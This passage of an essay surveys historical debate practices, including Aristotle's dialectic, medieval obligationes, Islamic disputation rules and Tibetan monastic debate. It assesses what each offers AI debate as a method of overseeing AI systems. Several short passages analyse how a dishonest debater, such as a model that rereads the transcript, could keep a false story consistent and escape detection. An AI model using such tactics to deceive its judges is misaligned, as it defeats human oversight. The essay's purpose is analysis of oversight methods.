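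The rule can make honest respondents accept false claims. Someone who has seen only white swans must grant that all swans are white, because they know of no exception. A questioner with enough examples can then use that false generalisation as a premise.

### Partners and opponents

Aristotle compares a discussion to a shared piece of work and says that anyone who hinders it, by asking contentious questions or refusing to grant the obvious, is a bad partner. The *Topics* provides no judge to punish such a partner. A questioner whose partner won't answer should take them to task or break off the discussion, and Aristotle blames a questioner who does neither and keeps asking. This is a remedy for evasion, but it works only if the questioner notices the evasion.

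In the same book, Aristotle teaches questioners to hide the conclusion they are working towards. He advises them to mix the premises for one conclusion with those for another, to leave the point they most want conceded until last, and to raise an occasional objection against themselves, because respondents are less wary of a questioner who seems impartial. He also suggests padding the argument with unnecessary material, since "in the multitude of details the whereabouts of the fallacy is obscured". Such padding is similar to an obfuscated argument, but milder. Elsewhere, Aristotle criticises an argument that takes more steps than it needs, because the extra steps conceal what it depends on.

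The *Sophistical Refutations* lists further tricks, such as talking too fast, making the respondent angry, and announcing a conclusion as if one had proved it. It calls contentious reasoning "foul fighting in disputation". Aristotle thought it fair, though bad form, to do anything against an opponent who will do anything to avoid seeming beaten. He preferred to avoid such opponents by not arguing with casual acquaintances. The Nyāya authors who defended tricks by comparing them to thorns were thinking of an opponent they couldn't avoid, and an AI debater can't choose its opponent either.

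### Burley's rules

From the early thirteenth century, European logicians wrote treatises on a kind of disputation called *obligationes*, after the duties the respondent takes on. Its most widely studied form is positio, or positing. Walter Burley, a master of arts at Oxford, gave the standard account in about 1302. Uckelman (2012) points out in *Interactive Logic in the Middle Ages* that his description of the two players' jobs is almost a quotation from the *Topics*. Unlike in the *Topics*, however, the starting statement is normally something both players know to be false, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes*, so there is no real question to settle.

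The opponent proposes the starting statement. If it could be true, the respondent accepts it and must grant it whenever it comes up again. The opponent then puts forward more statements, one at a time, and the respondent answers each by these rules:

1. Grant it if it follows from the starting statement, alone or together with earlier answers.
2. Deny it if it conflicts with the starting statement, alone or together with earlier answers.
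3. If it neither follows nor conflicts, it is irrelevant. Grant it if it is actually true, deny it if it is actually false, and say "I doubt it" if you don't know.

"Earlier answers" here means whatever the respondent has granted, plus the opposite of whatever they have correctly denied. All answers refer to the same moment. In an example from *Obligations, Sophisms and Insolubles* (Read, 2013), a respondent truthfully grants "You are sitting" and then stands up. If the opponent repeats the statement, the respondent should grant it again.

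The game ends when the respondent falls into a contradiction or the opponent calls "Time's up". The players can then review whether the respondent answered well. The rules restrict the respondent much more than the opponent, who may propose almost anything in any order.

Burley described five other kinds of obligation, including one in which the players give a word a new meaning. Suppose they agree that "A" means "donkey" in a true sentence and "man" in a false one, and the opponent tells the other player, a man, "You are A." If he grants this as true, "A" means "donkey", and he has granted that he is a donkey. If he denies it as false, "A" means "man", and he has denied that he is a man. Read quotes Burley's solution, which is never to accept a meaning that depends on whether the sentence containing it is true. Alice did something similar when she let the meaning of "rating" depend on Bob's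 objection.

### The Rome example

You are not in Rome and you are not a bishop. Your opponent starts with the statement "You are in Rome", and you accept it because it could be true.

The opponent now says, "You are not in Rome or you are a bishop." This neither follows from your being in Rome nor conflicts with it, since you might be in Rome and a bishop. It is therefore irrelevant, and you answer by the facts. You aren't actually in Rome, so the statement is true and you grant it.

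The next proposition is "You are a bishop". You have accepted that you are in Rome, and you have granted that either you aren't in Rome or you are a bishop. It follows that you are a bishop, so you must grant the proposition.

If the opponent had begun with "You are a bishop", you would have denied it because it was irrelevant and false. The longer statement would then have conflicted with your commitments to being in Rome and not being a bishop, so you would have had to deny it too, although it is true.

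In Burley's game, an opponent can use this method to make a respondent grant any falsehood that is compatible with a false starting statement. Burley knew this and listed it as a useful rule. Richard Kilvington, a fourteenth-century Oxford logician, objected that the respondent should grant only falsehoods that would be true if the starting statement were true, and that the order of the statements shouldn't matter. Going to Rome wouldn't make you a bishop, so on his view you should deny that you are one.

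Answers can also change during Burley's game. In Read's example, the starting statement is "The king is sitting or you are running". You don't know whether the king is sitting, so when the opponent says that he is, you doubt it. You aren't running, so you deny "You are running". The opponent then repeats that the king is sitting, and this time you must grant it, because it follows from the starting statement and your denial.

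### Swyneshed's alternative

In the early 1330s, Roger Swyneshed proposed a simpler test of relevance, under which a statement is relevant only if it follows from or conflicts with the starting statement alone. The respondent therefore doesn't have to remember earlier answers, and the order of the statements doesn't matter.

| Statement | Burley, longer statement first | Burley, "bishop" first | Swyneshed, either order |
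|---|---|---|---|
| You are not in Rome or you are a bishop | Grant | Deny | Grant |
| You are a bishop | Grant | Deny | Deny |

Being in Rome settles neither statement, so under Swyneshed's rules you answer both according to the facts, granting the first and denying the second. But you have also accepted that you are in Rome, and these three commitments can't all be true.

Swyneshed's own example has a stranger result, in which you must grant both halves of a sentence but deny the whole. You are sitting in Oxford, and the starting statement is "You are in Rome or you are running". An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry shows that you must grant "You are not in Rome" and "You are not running", since both are true and neither follows from the starting statement or conflicts with it. If the opponent then proposes "You are not in Rome and you are not running", you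 must deny it because it contradicts the starting statement.

Burley's rules therefore keep the respondent's commitments consistent, but the respondent may answer the same statement differently at different times. Swyneshed's rules prevent such changes but allow answers that are inconsistent with one another. Ralph Strode, a later logician, strongly objected to Swyneshed's version. Robert Fland described both and told respondents to choose whichever they liked.

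Burley's rules are more useful than Swyneshed's for catching a dishonest arguer, because they make every answer a commitment that the opponent can use later. Under Swyneshed's rules, the respondent can ignore everything except the starting statement.

### Consistency without truth

Scholars still disagree about what the obligational game was for. Read believes it was an exercise in logical disputation, and quotes an anonymous treatise of the 1330s that says the art trains respondents not to grant two incompatible things. The treatise compares a good respondent to a liar, who needs a good memory to avoid contradiction. No record of an actual game survives, so we don't know how often respondents stayed consistent.

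In principle, the respondent could always avoid contradiction. Read gives an argument for this that he credits to the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes. Let Σ be the starting statement together with all the answers so far, and suppose Σ is consistent. The opponent proposes a new statement, p. If Σ implies either p or not-p, the respondent can safely add the one it implies, because Σ already contained it in effect. If Σ implies neither, it rules out neither, and the respondent can add whichever is true. Σ therefore stays consistent however many statements the opponent proposes.

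The last step also works if the respondent adds whichever is more convenient. A skilled enough liar whose first claim is false but possible can therefore answer every later question without contradiction.

The main limit of these games as tests of honesty is that a liar can stay consistent by telling more lies. In the Rome example, one falsehood forced the respondent into a second, obvious one only because Burley's third rule required a truthful answer about the longer statement. A liar could deny that statement, say "I am in Rome and I am not a bishop", and remain consistent. Or suppose Bob asks Alice whether anyone has strengthened the bridge since last year's inspection. Nobody has, and Burley's rules would make her say so, because the answer is independent of her claim that the bridge can carry 40 tonnes. In a real dispute, she could say that engineers strengthened it in the spring, and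 invent a contractor and a date. Bob would need the council's records to refute her.

Keeping a false story consistent takes effort, as the 2018 proposal for AI debate assumed. Cross-examination relies on this difficulty, both in courts and in OpenAI's debates between people. Staying consistent is much harder for someone who has to answer quickly from memory than for a model that can reread the whole transcript before each reply.

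A contradiction can also mislead the judge, because it proves that at least one of the respondent's statements is false but not which one. In the argument about pleasure, the thesis might be true and the respondent might have been wrong to agree that some pleasures make people worse. An honest respondent with a true thesis can therefore lose through one careless answer, while a careful liar can avoid contradiction.

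Uckelman (2012), in *Medieval Disputationes de obligationibus as Formal Dialogue Systems*, rebuilt Burley's game as a protocol for conversations between artificial agents, using a logic that tracks what each agent knows. Uckelman classes it as a new kind of dialogue, for checking consistency. A working protocol also has to specify which facts the players share and which inferences they accept. Burley noticed part of this problem. If the starting statement is that Marcus is running, the respondent needn't grant that Tully is running until the players have made explicit that Marcus and Tully are the same man.

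Logical proof also leaves its premises untested. Dutilh Novaes, in *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction*, traces deduction partly to Greek dialectic and treats a proof as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic. The sceptic grants the premises and then looks for a counterexample to each step. If no step has one, the conclusion is true provided the premises are.

A questioner who is no expert can still expose ignorance. The *Sophistical Refutations* observes that every subject has consequences that an outsider may know, and that anyone who doesn't know them can't know the subject. For example, a patient who knows that the heart pumps blood can catch a false doctor who thinks it digests food. This is encouraging for AI debate, but the test can't confirm expertise, since a false doctor might also know that the heart pumps blood.

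### The disputed question

Medieval universities used a different format, the disputed question, when they wanted an answer to a real problem. In thirteenth-century Paris and Oxford, a master announced a question in advance, such as whether the world had always existed. Other masters and students raised arguments on both sides, and an advanced student, called a bachelor, replied to them as respondent. The master presided and stepped in where necessary.

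The master gave his determination at a later session, often on the next teaching day. He put the arguments in order, stated his own answer with reasons, and replied to the arguments against it. Thomas Aquinas's *Summa theologiae*, a theological textbook from the 1260s and 1270s, follows the same pattern. The article on whether God exists begins with two objections, that an infinitely good God would leave no room for evil and that natural causes and human will explain everything without God. Aquinas then gives five arguments that God exists, and ends by answering each objection separately.

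The determination corrected several weaknesses of the question-and-answer games. If the bachelor couldn't answer an objection, that didn't settle the question, because the master could supply a better answer. The delay also gave the master time to think, and the *Sophistical Refutations* notes that traps that are hard to foresee under questioning are easier to see at leisure. And since the master was supposed to reply to the opposing arguments, listeners could see whether he had answered a strong objection or avoided it.

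Disputation relied on the master knowing more than the debaters, whereas AI debate has to work even when the judge knows less. The master also wasn't an independent judge, since he had chosen the question and the respondent was often his student. Even expert masters could disagree. Bonaventure and Aquinas both taught theology at Paris, but Bonaventure thought that reason alone could prove the world had a beginning, and Aquinas thought it could not.

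## Islamic rules of disputation and the limits on objections

In the Islamic discipline of *ādāb al-baḥth wa-l-munāẓara*, roughly "the manners of inquiry and disputation", a claimant has to prove a thesis and a questioner may attack it in only three ways. Unlike Aristotle's respondent, who had to avoid contradiction but never had to prove anything, the claimant starts with the whole burden of proof. The rules determine when that burden passes to the questioner.

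Muslim scholars had debated law and theology under older sets of rules for centuries before Shams al-Dīn al-Samarqandī, a logician and jurist, gave Islamic disputation its general form around 1300. In *The development of dialectic and argumentation theory in post-classical Islamic intellectual history*, Karabela (2011) describes how the separate debating methods of theologians, jurists, philosophers, grammarians and poets merged into one system for every subject. Ottoman scholars later wrote manuals for students. Ahmed Taşköprüzade (1495–1561), a professor who became judge of Istanbul, wrote one only a few pages long, which Arif (2020) translates in *The Art of Debate in Islam*.

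### The claimant, the questioner and the terms

Taşköprüzade defines disputation as a thoughtful investigation by two opposing sides who want to discover the truth. The claimant states a thesis and gives a proof, and the questioner looks for faults. Someone who only reports another person's claim doesn't have to prove it, and the questioner may ask them only whether the report is accurate.

According to *Sequencing Critical Moves for Ethical Argumentation Practice* (Oruç, Üzelgün and Sadek, 2023), the debate opens with an agreement on basic terms. Taşköprüzade also tells debaters to avoid ambiguous and unfamiliar words, and allows them to ask for clarification. Agreeing on terms early makes it harder to shift their meaning later, but only if someone foresees which terms will cause trouble.

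Other rules of conduct forbid digressing, shouting, laughing, belittling the opponent and attacking a statement before understanding it. Taşköprüzade advises against debating people of high rank, presumably because a questioner in awe of the claimant won't object freely.

The three objections are easiest to follow on a single argument. Sāçaqlizāde, an eighteenth-century Ottoman author, imagines a philosopher who offers this proof:

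1. Whatever is an effect of an eternal being is eternal.
2. The world is an effect of an eternal being.
3. Therefore the world is eternal.

The questioner might be a theologian who agrees that the world is an effect of an eternal being, God, but believes that the world had a beginning.

### Asking for proof of a premise

The questioner may ask the claimant to prove a particular premise, a move known as *manʿ*. Here the theologian would ask why everything that an eternal being causes must be eternal. The questioner doesn't have to give a reason for doubting the premise, but may, for example by suggesting that an eternal being could choose to start something at a particular time.

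The burden of proof stays with the claimant, who can prove the premise, point out that it is self-evident or that the questioner has already granted it, or offer a different proof of the thesis. Refuting the questioner's reason for doubt usually doesn't establish the premise. Suppose the philosopher shows that an eternal being never makes new choices. The theologian could still doubt the premise on other grounds, perhaps because some effects have to wait for a further condition. Arif explains that the claimant should therefore attack the reason only if there is no other possible ground for doubt. This prevents a common evasion, in which a speaker who can't support a claim refutes one bad objection to it instead.

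### Showing that the proof would prove something false

A refutation (*naqḍ*) attacks the proof as a whole. The questioner shows that the same reasoning would establish something false, or that it is circular or leads to an infinite regress. Sāçaqlizāde's questioner replaces the world with daily events:

1. Whatever is an effect of an eternal being is eternal.
2. Daily events are effects of an eternal being.
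3. Therefore daily events are eternal.

This morning's rain is not eternal, so the reasoning contains an error. The error must lie in the premise that the two proofs share, because both sides accept that God causes daily events. In a longer proof, the questioner could show that there was an error without finding it. Taşköprüzade has a separate term, *ḥall*, for identifying exactly where the error is. Bob could use a refutation against Alice's 4,000-step calculation by showing that the same method would approve a bridge that has already collapsed.

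The questioner must produce the false result, not merely say that the proof fails. The claimant must then answer the refutation or find another proof. The philosopher might reply that daily events also depend on earlier events, whereas the world as a whole depends only on its eternal cause. If that difference holds up, the refutation fails and the questioner has to find a new one. The claimant can attack the questioner's evidence here, unlike in a request for proof, because a refutation without evidence has no force. The philosopher could also accept that this morning's rain has always existed, but that would be hard to defend.

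Oruç and colleagues note that even a successful refutation doesn't show that the thesis is false. For example, the world might be eternal for some reason the philosopher hasn't thought of.

### Proving the opposite

In a counter-proof (*muʿāraḍa*), the questioner offers a proof of the opposite conclusion without disputing the claimant's proof. The theologian might argue that the world had a beginning because it changes and whatever changes had a beginning. If this proof is as strong as the philosopher's, neither gives enough reason to accept its conclusion.

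The two sides now exchange roles. The theologian carries the burden of proof, and the philosopher may use any of the three objections, such as asking why whatever changes must have had a beginning. *Responses to ADAB Team's Preliminary Questions* (Young, 2022) sets out a sample debate in which the counter-proof then fails and the original thesis wins. That seems fair because the claimant's proof has already withstood a request for proof and a refutation. Without that, the failure of a proof that the world had a beginning would be a poor reason to think it eternal.

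| Objection | What it attacks | What the questioner must supply | Who carries the burden of proof next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for proof (*manʿ*) | One premise | Nothing, though a reason for doubt is permitted | The claimant |
| Refutation (*naqḍ*) | The whole proof | Evidence that the proof fails | The claimant, until they answer the evidence; then the questioner |
| Counter-proof (*muʿāraḍa*) | The thesis | A proof of the opposite | The questioner, who becomes the claimant |

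Samarqandī gave debaters standard wording for their objections. To announce a counter-proof, a questioner grants that the claimant's proof points to its conclusion and adds, in Young's translation, "still we have that which negates it". The claimant then knows what kind of answer to give.

Scholars disagreed about the order in which to raise the objections. Sadek, Oruç and colleagues compare three proposals in *Towards a Munāẓara-Inspired Ethical Argumentation and Debate Model*. Al-Jurjānī (d. 1413) recommended a request for proof, then a refutation, then a counter-proof. Mullā Ḥanafī put the refutation first, and Sāçaqlizāde put it last. All three wanted the questioner to ask for proof of doubtful premises before offering a counter-proof. Young explains that a questioner who objects in the wrong order may concede a premise nobody has tested. If the theologian begins with a counter-proof,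 the philosopher's premise about eternal causes goes unexamined.

### Usurpation and stubborn denial

A questioner commits usurpation (*ghaṣb*), or takes over the claimant's job, by trying to disprove a premise before the claimant has argued for it. For example, the theologian might try to prove that eternal beings can cause temporary things without first asking the philosopher to support the premise that they can't. Taşköprüzade says that established scholars don't admit such an argument because it could throw the debate into disorder. The questioner may use it once the claimant has given a proof of the premise.

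The rule prevents the claimant from gaining an undeserved advantage. If the theologian's disproof failed, listeners might take the philosopher's premise to be true, though the philosopher had never supported it. A questioner with a sound disproof loses little by waiting. However, a disproof can be hard to tell from a permitted reason for doubt. Oruç and colleagues report that the questioner could mention an observation or a piece of information, but could not present premises that led to a conclusion. The theologian may therefore suggest that an eternal being could choose when to act, but presenting the same thought as a proof would be usurpation.

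Stubborn denial (*mukābara*) means rejecting something without the support that the rules require. Taşköprüzade applies the term to a refutation without evidence and a counter-proof without an argument. It also covers doubting a self-evident premise without an argument. The theologian may ask for proof that the effects of an eternal being are eternal, but not that this morning's rain began this morning, which is self-evident.

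Al-Jurjānī defined stubborn denial as arguing to silence an opponent instead of showing the truth, or as rejecting what one knows to be true. Taşköprüzade's version is easier to apply because listeners can check whether a questioner has given any evidence, but can't easily check what the questioner believes.

Claimants commit a corresponding fault when they insist on a claim without arguing for it. Oruç (2022), in *What Do We Do with Arguments?*, points out that scholars named such breaches of procedure after vices, such as arrogance and hastiness. Practising the rules was supposed to make debaters better people as well as better reasoners.

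### The argument that every debate must end

Taşköprüzade recognised two endings. Either the claimant falls silent because they have no further proof (*ifḥām*), or the questioner has to accept the thesis because the proof has reached premises that are self-evident or that the questioner has conceded (*ilzām*). He argued that every debate must end in one of these ways, since neither side can carry on for ever. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

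1. The questioner asks for proof of a premise.
2. If the claimant has no proof, the claimant falls silent and the debate ends.
3. If the claimant gives a proof, it has premises of its own, and the questioner may ask for proof of those.
4. Nobody can continue this for ever, so eventually the claimant runs out of proofs or the questioner runs out of premises to challenge.

The last step is the weak one, because although people get tired and every debate stops, it may stop before either side has finished. Arif explains that the claimant carries the burden of proof, so failing to prove the thesis counts as defeat. A questioner could then win by asking for one more proof than the claimant can give. The only protection against this is a set of premises that both sides must accept without proof.

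Samarqandī thought that each science supplied such premises. He writes, in a passage Young translates, that anyone inquiring into a science must concede certain propositions, and that different sciences call for different standards of proof. Geometry has the strongest proofs, but in law overwhelming probability is enough, so a questioner normally can't demand a geometrical proof that an act is a duty. This works well for two jurists of the same school, who have studied the same texts, but people with less in common may dispute the starting points. Young suggests that they could pause the debate and argue about the disputed principle first. But that argument also needs common premises, and two people who disagree about the laws of logic may not find any.

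Someone who accepts nothing without proof could keep a debate going indefinitely. The thinkers Mihirig (2020) discusses did not believe anyone could refute such a sceptic. They held that a proper debate requires the possibility of agreeing on some premises. The argument for termination therefore applies only to people who already share enough beliefs and don't stubbornly deny them.

Even when the argument works, a debate that must end may be very long. Suppose every proof has two premises, and the claimant reaches self-evident ones only at the tenth level. A questioner who challenged every premise above that level would make 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 512 = 1,022 requests for proof. If the thesis were false and the questioner always knew which premise was false, ten requests would be enough. The rules protect a questioner who doesn't know where the error is, but they don't shorten the search.

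Claimants can also prolong a debate by replacing one failed proof with another, which Taşköprüzade allows. Molla Fenârî, an early Ottoman jurist, was stricter about legal arguments. Suppose a jurist argues that the law forbids a drink because it intoxicates. If the questioner doubts that this is the reason, the jurist may offer new evidence that it is. But if the jurist responds to an objection by switching to a different reason for the ban, the session ends. This rule stops claimants from trying one bad argument after another, though it can also defeat someone who gave the wrong reason for a correct ruling.

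A proper ending doesn't guarantee a true conclusion either. The philosopher and the theologian both accept that an eternal being caused the world, so neither tests that premise. An atheist would ask for proof of it, and the same philosopher might then lose. A questioner who has to accept a thesis does so because it follows from their own beliefs, which may be false. If the claimant falls silent instead, the debate shows only that this claimant ran out of proofs.

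Taşköprüzade's manual doesn't provide for a judge. If the philosopher calls a premise self-evident and the theologian disagrees, one may accuse the other of stubborn denial, but nobody has the authority to decide between them. Scholars at Ibn Haldun University in Istanbul want to adapt the rules for student debates. Young, who advised them, asked whether such debates should have a referee, what qualifications the referee would need and how to guarantee the referee's neutrality.

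## Tibetan monastic debate and its fixed answers

Tibetan monks also debate without a referee, but they limit the defender to a few set answers, which makes it much easier to see what the two sides disagree about. The practice is most prominent in the Geluk school, to which the Dalai Lamas belong, and took its present form in the twelfth century. It draws on Dharmakīrti's logic, but the monks mostly try to expose contradictions rather than state proofs. Dreyfus, the first Westerner to earn the Geluk school's highest degree, describes the practice from experience in *Tibetan Monastic Education* (2003).

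### A debate in the courtyard

The monks pair off in the monastery courtyard. The defender sits on the ground and the challenger stands. After calling on Mañjuśrī, the bodhisattva of wisdom, the challenger asks a question in a voice so low that bystanders can barely hear it. The defender replies with a thesis, and the challenger may ask what its terms mean. The two need to agree on these meanings before the main argument starts, though the challenger tries to hide where the questions are leading and the defender tries to guess. The challenger claps with each question, more loudly as the attack takes shape. A good debate can last for hours and attract a circle of listeners, some of whom join in.

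The defender must put forward a true thesis and answer for it. The challenger's questions must be clear and relevant and must follow from what has been said, but what they assert needn't be true. Daniel Perdue, an American scholar of the tradition whom Dreyfus quotes, writes that the challenger is "not subject to reprisal" for asking them. Asia Society's *Tibetan Buddhist Debate* compares stating a proof of one's own to making a promise. A challenger usually states a consequence of the defender's statements instead, which lets them press a conclusion they think is absurd. But a challenger who wins hasn't established the opposite thesis, because nobody has defended it.

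### The four answers

A typical consequence is "It follows that sound is impermanent, because it is a product." It depends on an unstated general rule, which the monks call the pervasion, that all products are impermanent. The defender may accept the consequence, reject the reason or reject the rule. If the challenger says only "It follows that sound is impermanent", without a reason, the defender must either accept it or ask "why?".

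| The defender's answer | What it means here | What the challenger does next |
|---|---|---|
| "I accept" | Sound is impermanent | Draws further consequences from this |
| "Why?" | Sound is not impermanent | Gives a reason, or makes the defender affirm the denial |
| "The reason is not established" | Sound is not a product | Argues that sound is a product |
| "There is no pervasion" | Being a product doesn't guarantee being impermanent | Argues that all products are impermanent |

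If someone argues that all dogs are primates because they are mammals, the right answer is "there is no pervasion", since dogs are mammals but not all mammals are primates. If they argue that all dogs are intelligent because they are primates, the right answer is "the reason is not established", since dogs are not primates. Each answer identifies the disputed premise, so neither side can spend time arguing about the wrong one. In *Debate in action*, a class based on Perdue's textbook, Chodron teaches the challenger's possible replies to each answer separately.

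The short list of answers has drawbacks. In Geluk practice, "why?" amounts to a denial, so the challenger can immediately reply "It follows that sound is not impermanent", and the defender has to accept. Burley's respondent could say "I doubt it", but a Tibetan defender who doesn't know has to take a side. The thirteenth-century scholar Sapen noticed that Dharmakīrti's defender had to specify whether a bad reason proved the opposite or left the matter open, whereas the Tibetan answer "there is no pervasion" covers both.

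The defender may also say "the subject is faulty" if a question is ambiguous or loaded. Dreyfus's example is "Did you bring back the computer you stole?", which nobody can answer directly without admitting to theft. Explanations outside the set answers are unwelcome. If a struggling defender begins "What I really mean is", the challenger may insist on one of the set answers, or mock them by pretending that a great teacher is about to deliver a sermon.

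Fixed answers are a practical remedy for evasion, because everyone can hear whether the defender has given one. It is harder to tell whether the defender has answered the question the challenger meant. In *science at monastery gets real*, van Vugt (2017) reports learning several tricks while helping monks translate their debates. One was to interpret a question differently when you don't know the answer.

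### The mountain that lasts only a moment

Dreyfus works through a debate about the definition of impermanence, which is "that which is momentary". The challenger asks whether a moment is short or long, and the defender says that it is short. The debate then goes roughly as follows:

1. The challenger says, "It follows that things last only briefly, because they are momentary." Rejecting the reason would mean denying the Buddhist doctrine that things are momentary, and rejecting the pervasion would contradict the defender's own explanation of a moment. The defender says, "I accept."
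2. The challenger points to a mountain. "It follows that this mountain lasts only briefly, because it is momentary." The defender accepts this too. The challenger objects that the mountain has stood for millions of years, and asks whether the defender has ever met a person older than a moment. The defender gives way and agrees that some things, including the mountain, are older than a moment.
3. "It follows that the mountain lasts longer than a moment, because it is older than a moment." The defender could say "there is no pervasion" and try to distinguish being older from lasting longer. If that fails, the defender has to accept.
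4. The challenger repeats the first consequence. The defender can't accept it now, having agreed that the mountain lasts. "The reason is not established" would start a new debate, in which the challenger would have to prove that things are momentary. The only other answer is "there is no pervasion", which contradicts what the defender said about moments at the start. The defender gives it, and the challenger announces, "The root thesis is finished."

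By Geluk standards, the defender had already made a mistake before the first consequence. Geluk scholars hold that a thing is momentary because it has successive parts in time and is always changing, so a mountain can be both momentary and old. Scholars from other schools would have defended the original answer. They believe that only a series of similar moments really exists, and that this series creates a useful but false impression of a lasting mountain. So they could have kept saying "I accept" at step 2, however odd it sounded.

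### Noise and gestures as penalties

For the monks, a defender is trapped exactly when every available answer would contradict an earlier one. Suppose the defender has said that sound is permanent, that whatever is permanent is not produced, and that sound is produced. The challenger says, "It follows that sound is not produced, because it is permanent." The first statement prevents the defender from rejecting the reason, the second from rejecting the pervasion, and the third from accepting the conclusion.

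The challenger then circles the defender's head three times with the right hand, shouting "These are the three circles!", and in a formal debate the crowd shouts too. In practice, challengers do this after any answer they think is mistaken, so the penalty can come before anyone has shown that the answer is wrong. Defenders in degree examinations wear a hat, which they must take off if they lose. If they don't, the challenger may grab it. When announcing the end of the root thesis, the challenger slaps the back of one hand against the other palm. Some repeat the announcement several times with humiliating comments.

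The crowd also punishes delay. If the defender hesitates, the challenger claps in threes and calls "*chir, chir, chir*" ("why"), and at a formal debate the audience joins in. Someone may ask whether the defender is absorbed in meditation. This pressure gives a dishonest defender less time to invent a consistent story, but it is equally hard on an honest defender who needs to think.

Challengers don't have to defend a thesis, but they can still be embarrassed. One who runs out of questions at a formal debate may stand speechless for a couple of minutes before the abbot or disciplinarian ends it. This discourages challengers from attacking without a plan.

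Crowds reward wit as well as logic. While Dreyfus was defending at his own examination, the abbot made a joke implying that his answers were weak, and the assembly laughed. Dreyfus dared them to back up their laughter, which drew a loud reaction from the audience. He writes that he had won the exchange, though his retort did not address the subject of the debate. In *Review of Kenneth Liberman, Dialectical Practice in Tibetan Philosophical Culture*, Komarovski (2009) lists ridicule and repetition among the debating techniques that Liberman, a sociologist, analysed.

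### Peers in place of a judge

Sapen described a debate as ending with a witness who summarises the argument and names the winner, but actual Tibetan debates have no such witness. Dreyfus suggests they don't need one, because it takes no special skill to notice that someone has directly contradicted themselves. That is true of the last step in the mountain debate. But the challenger reached that step by treating "older than a moment" as implying "lasts longer than a moment", and listeners need some skill to judge whether that was fair.

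Not all debates end in a contradiction. The defender may say something ridiculous, the challenger may trail off, or neither may make progress. No formal criteria exist for deciding these cases, and listeners often disagree about who did better. Monks prefer to end with a contradiction because a blatant absurdity is hard to distinguish from a surprising truth.

The listeners are at least well trained. At Sera Jey, one of the main Geluk monasteries, students move through fifteen classes, the first three of which teach debate itself. They debate with the same classmates day after day. Van Vugt, Pollock and colleagues (2020), in *Inter-brain Synchronization in the Practice of Tibetan Monastic Debate*, estimate that monks practise for about 5 hours a day on at least 250 days a year, which gives experienced monks between 16,250 and 20,000 hours of practice. To keep winning with a trick, a debater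 therefore has to fool the same classmates repeatedly, and they have probably tried it themselves.

Teachers have limited authority in the courtyard. Students in the same class choose different teachers, whose conflicting views give them more to debate. Saying that something is true "because my teacher said so" amounts to admitting that you can't think for yourself.

In Tibet before 1959, examinations were a weak check on learning. Students moved up whether or not they had learned much, and more experienced scholars answered for candidates who did badly. The abbot chose candidates for the highest degree by reputation, and those he passed over often suspected bias. The chosen candidates then took a preliminary examination at the Dalai Lama's summer palace, the only one of the three stages they could fail.

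In the next stage, the candidate answers questions for up to ten hours in front of the whole monastery, whose members are expected to help the challengers. Nobody fails, but hundreds or thousands of people learn how good the candidate is. Monasteries in exile now test students every year, and in 1995 the Geluk authorities decided to require seven years of written examinations for the highest degree.

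### Inquiry or settled doctrine

Tibetan scholars disagree about what debate is for, according to Dreyfus. Some consider it a way to absorb the great texts, and are happy for a challenger to support a point by quoting an authority. Others consider it a form of inquiry and see a quotation as a sign of weakness, and a defender can often explain it away. Quoting is common, although Buddhist logic doesn't allow a citation to prove something that can be established in another way. Tom Tillemans, a scholar of Buddhist logic, has argued that Dharmakīrti did not regard an appeal to scripture as a full proof.

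Much evidence indicates that debate trains students in settled doctrine. They memorise the main texts before debating them, and interpret them using commentaries and their own monastery's manual. Newland (1996) explains in *Debate Manuals (Yig cha) in dGe lugs Monastic Colleges* that students also memorise large parts of these manuals, which contain debates that follow the same rules as those in the courtyard. Dreyfus found that scholars freely questioned particular interpretations but tended to return to the official ones. In an introduction quoted in *Debate in Tibetan Buddhism* (2011), Perdue says the purposes of debate are to defeat misconceptions, establish a defensible view and clear away objections to it. Someone who already holds the approved view could do all of that without doubting it.

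The best evidence for inquiry is that a defender may deny a basic Buddhist doctrine. At step 4 of the mountain debate, the defender can do this by answering "the reason is not established", and the challenger must then prove the doctrine on the spot. Dreyfus imagines the defender adding that everyone knows what Dharmakīrti would say, but not yet what the challenger can do. The defender may win, but might then joke that Buddhism would have died out long ago if all Buddhists argued as badly as the challenger. Both sides take it for granted that the doctrine is true and that the challenger defended it poorly.

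How open a debate is also depends on its subject. Monks debate logic and the philosophy of emptiness as open problems. When they debate monastic discipline, they mainly aim to absorb its rules, because they believe that reason can't discover moral rules.

Kenneth Liberman lived for three years at Tibetan monastic universities, filming debates that he then transcribed and analysed turn by turn. He argues that the debates' formal structures "both empower and constrain thinking". That seems right, because the practice is well suited to finding out what a position implies and whether an interpretation of a doctrine is coherent, but is much less likely to overturn a belief that everyone present shares.

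### Studies of debating monks

Van Vugt and colleagues used electrode caps to record the brain activity of both debaters at once at Sera Jey. They recorded 26 varied debates in a first study and 54 debates in a second, more controlled study, always pairing monks of similar experience. In the second study, the less experienced monks had trained for an average of 5.3 years and the more experienced monks for 16.1. Each pair debated altruism, first for 10 minutes to test their knowledge of the text and then for 15 minutes to expose inconsistencies.

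One type of brain wave was more synchronised between the two debaters when they agreed than when they disagreed. The evidence for this was weak in the first study and strong in the second. Another type, which the researchers associate with absorption, increased during debates in both studies. It increased more in experienced monks, though in the second study this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

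These measurements are difficult to interpret. Observers had to guess when the debaters agreed, and only about 20% of the original observer's ratings fell within periods that all the later raters also identified. The supposed sign of absorption might reflect effort or fatigue. Experienced monks have also spent longer living in a monastery, which could explain the difference. Most importantly for the question of truth, the researchers didn't test whether correct theses survived more often than incorrect ones, and two debaters can agree on something false.

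Kaushik, Moye and colleagues (2022), in *Decoding the cognitive states of attention and distraction in a real-life setting*, recorded 24 monks in 46 debates. Three senior monks watched the videos and marked 184 moments of attention and 302 of distraction. A machine-learning model used brain activity to distinguish the two with up to 95.86% accuracy. The senior monks rated how focused the debaters were, not how well they reasoned.

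Other researchers have looked for lasting effects. *Effect of Contemplative Monastic Debate Practice on Emotion Regulation and Experience* compared non-monks who had attended a month-long debate retreat with a control group. The retreat group reported less difficulty regulating their emotions, but no difference in how positive or negative those emotions were. In *Transformative Power of Monastic Debate and Analytical Meditation*, van Vugt and Mishra found happier moods after a month of training, but they had not yet found a suitable control group.

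The only direct test of reasoning is in Moye's *Cultural Ripples and Brain Waves* (2023). Moye had expected debate training to help, but Western students did better than both novice and experienced monks on tests of logic, complex working memory and memory for associations. Moye took this as a reason to doubt that the tests were fair to people from different cultures. It could also mean that skill in debate doesn't transfer to written puzzles.

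## The common-law trial

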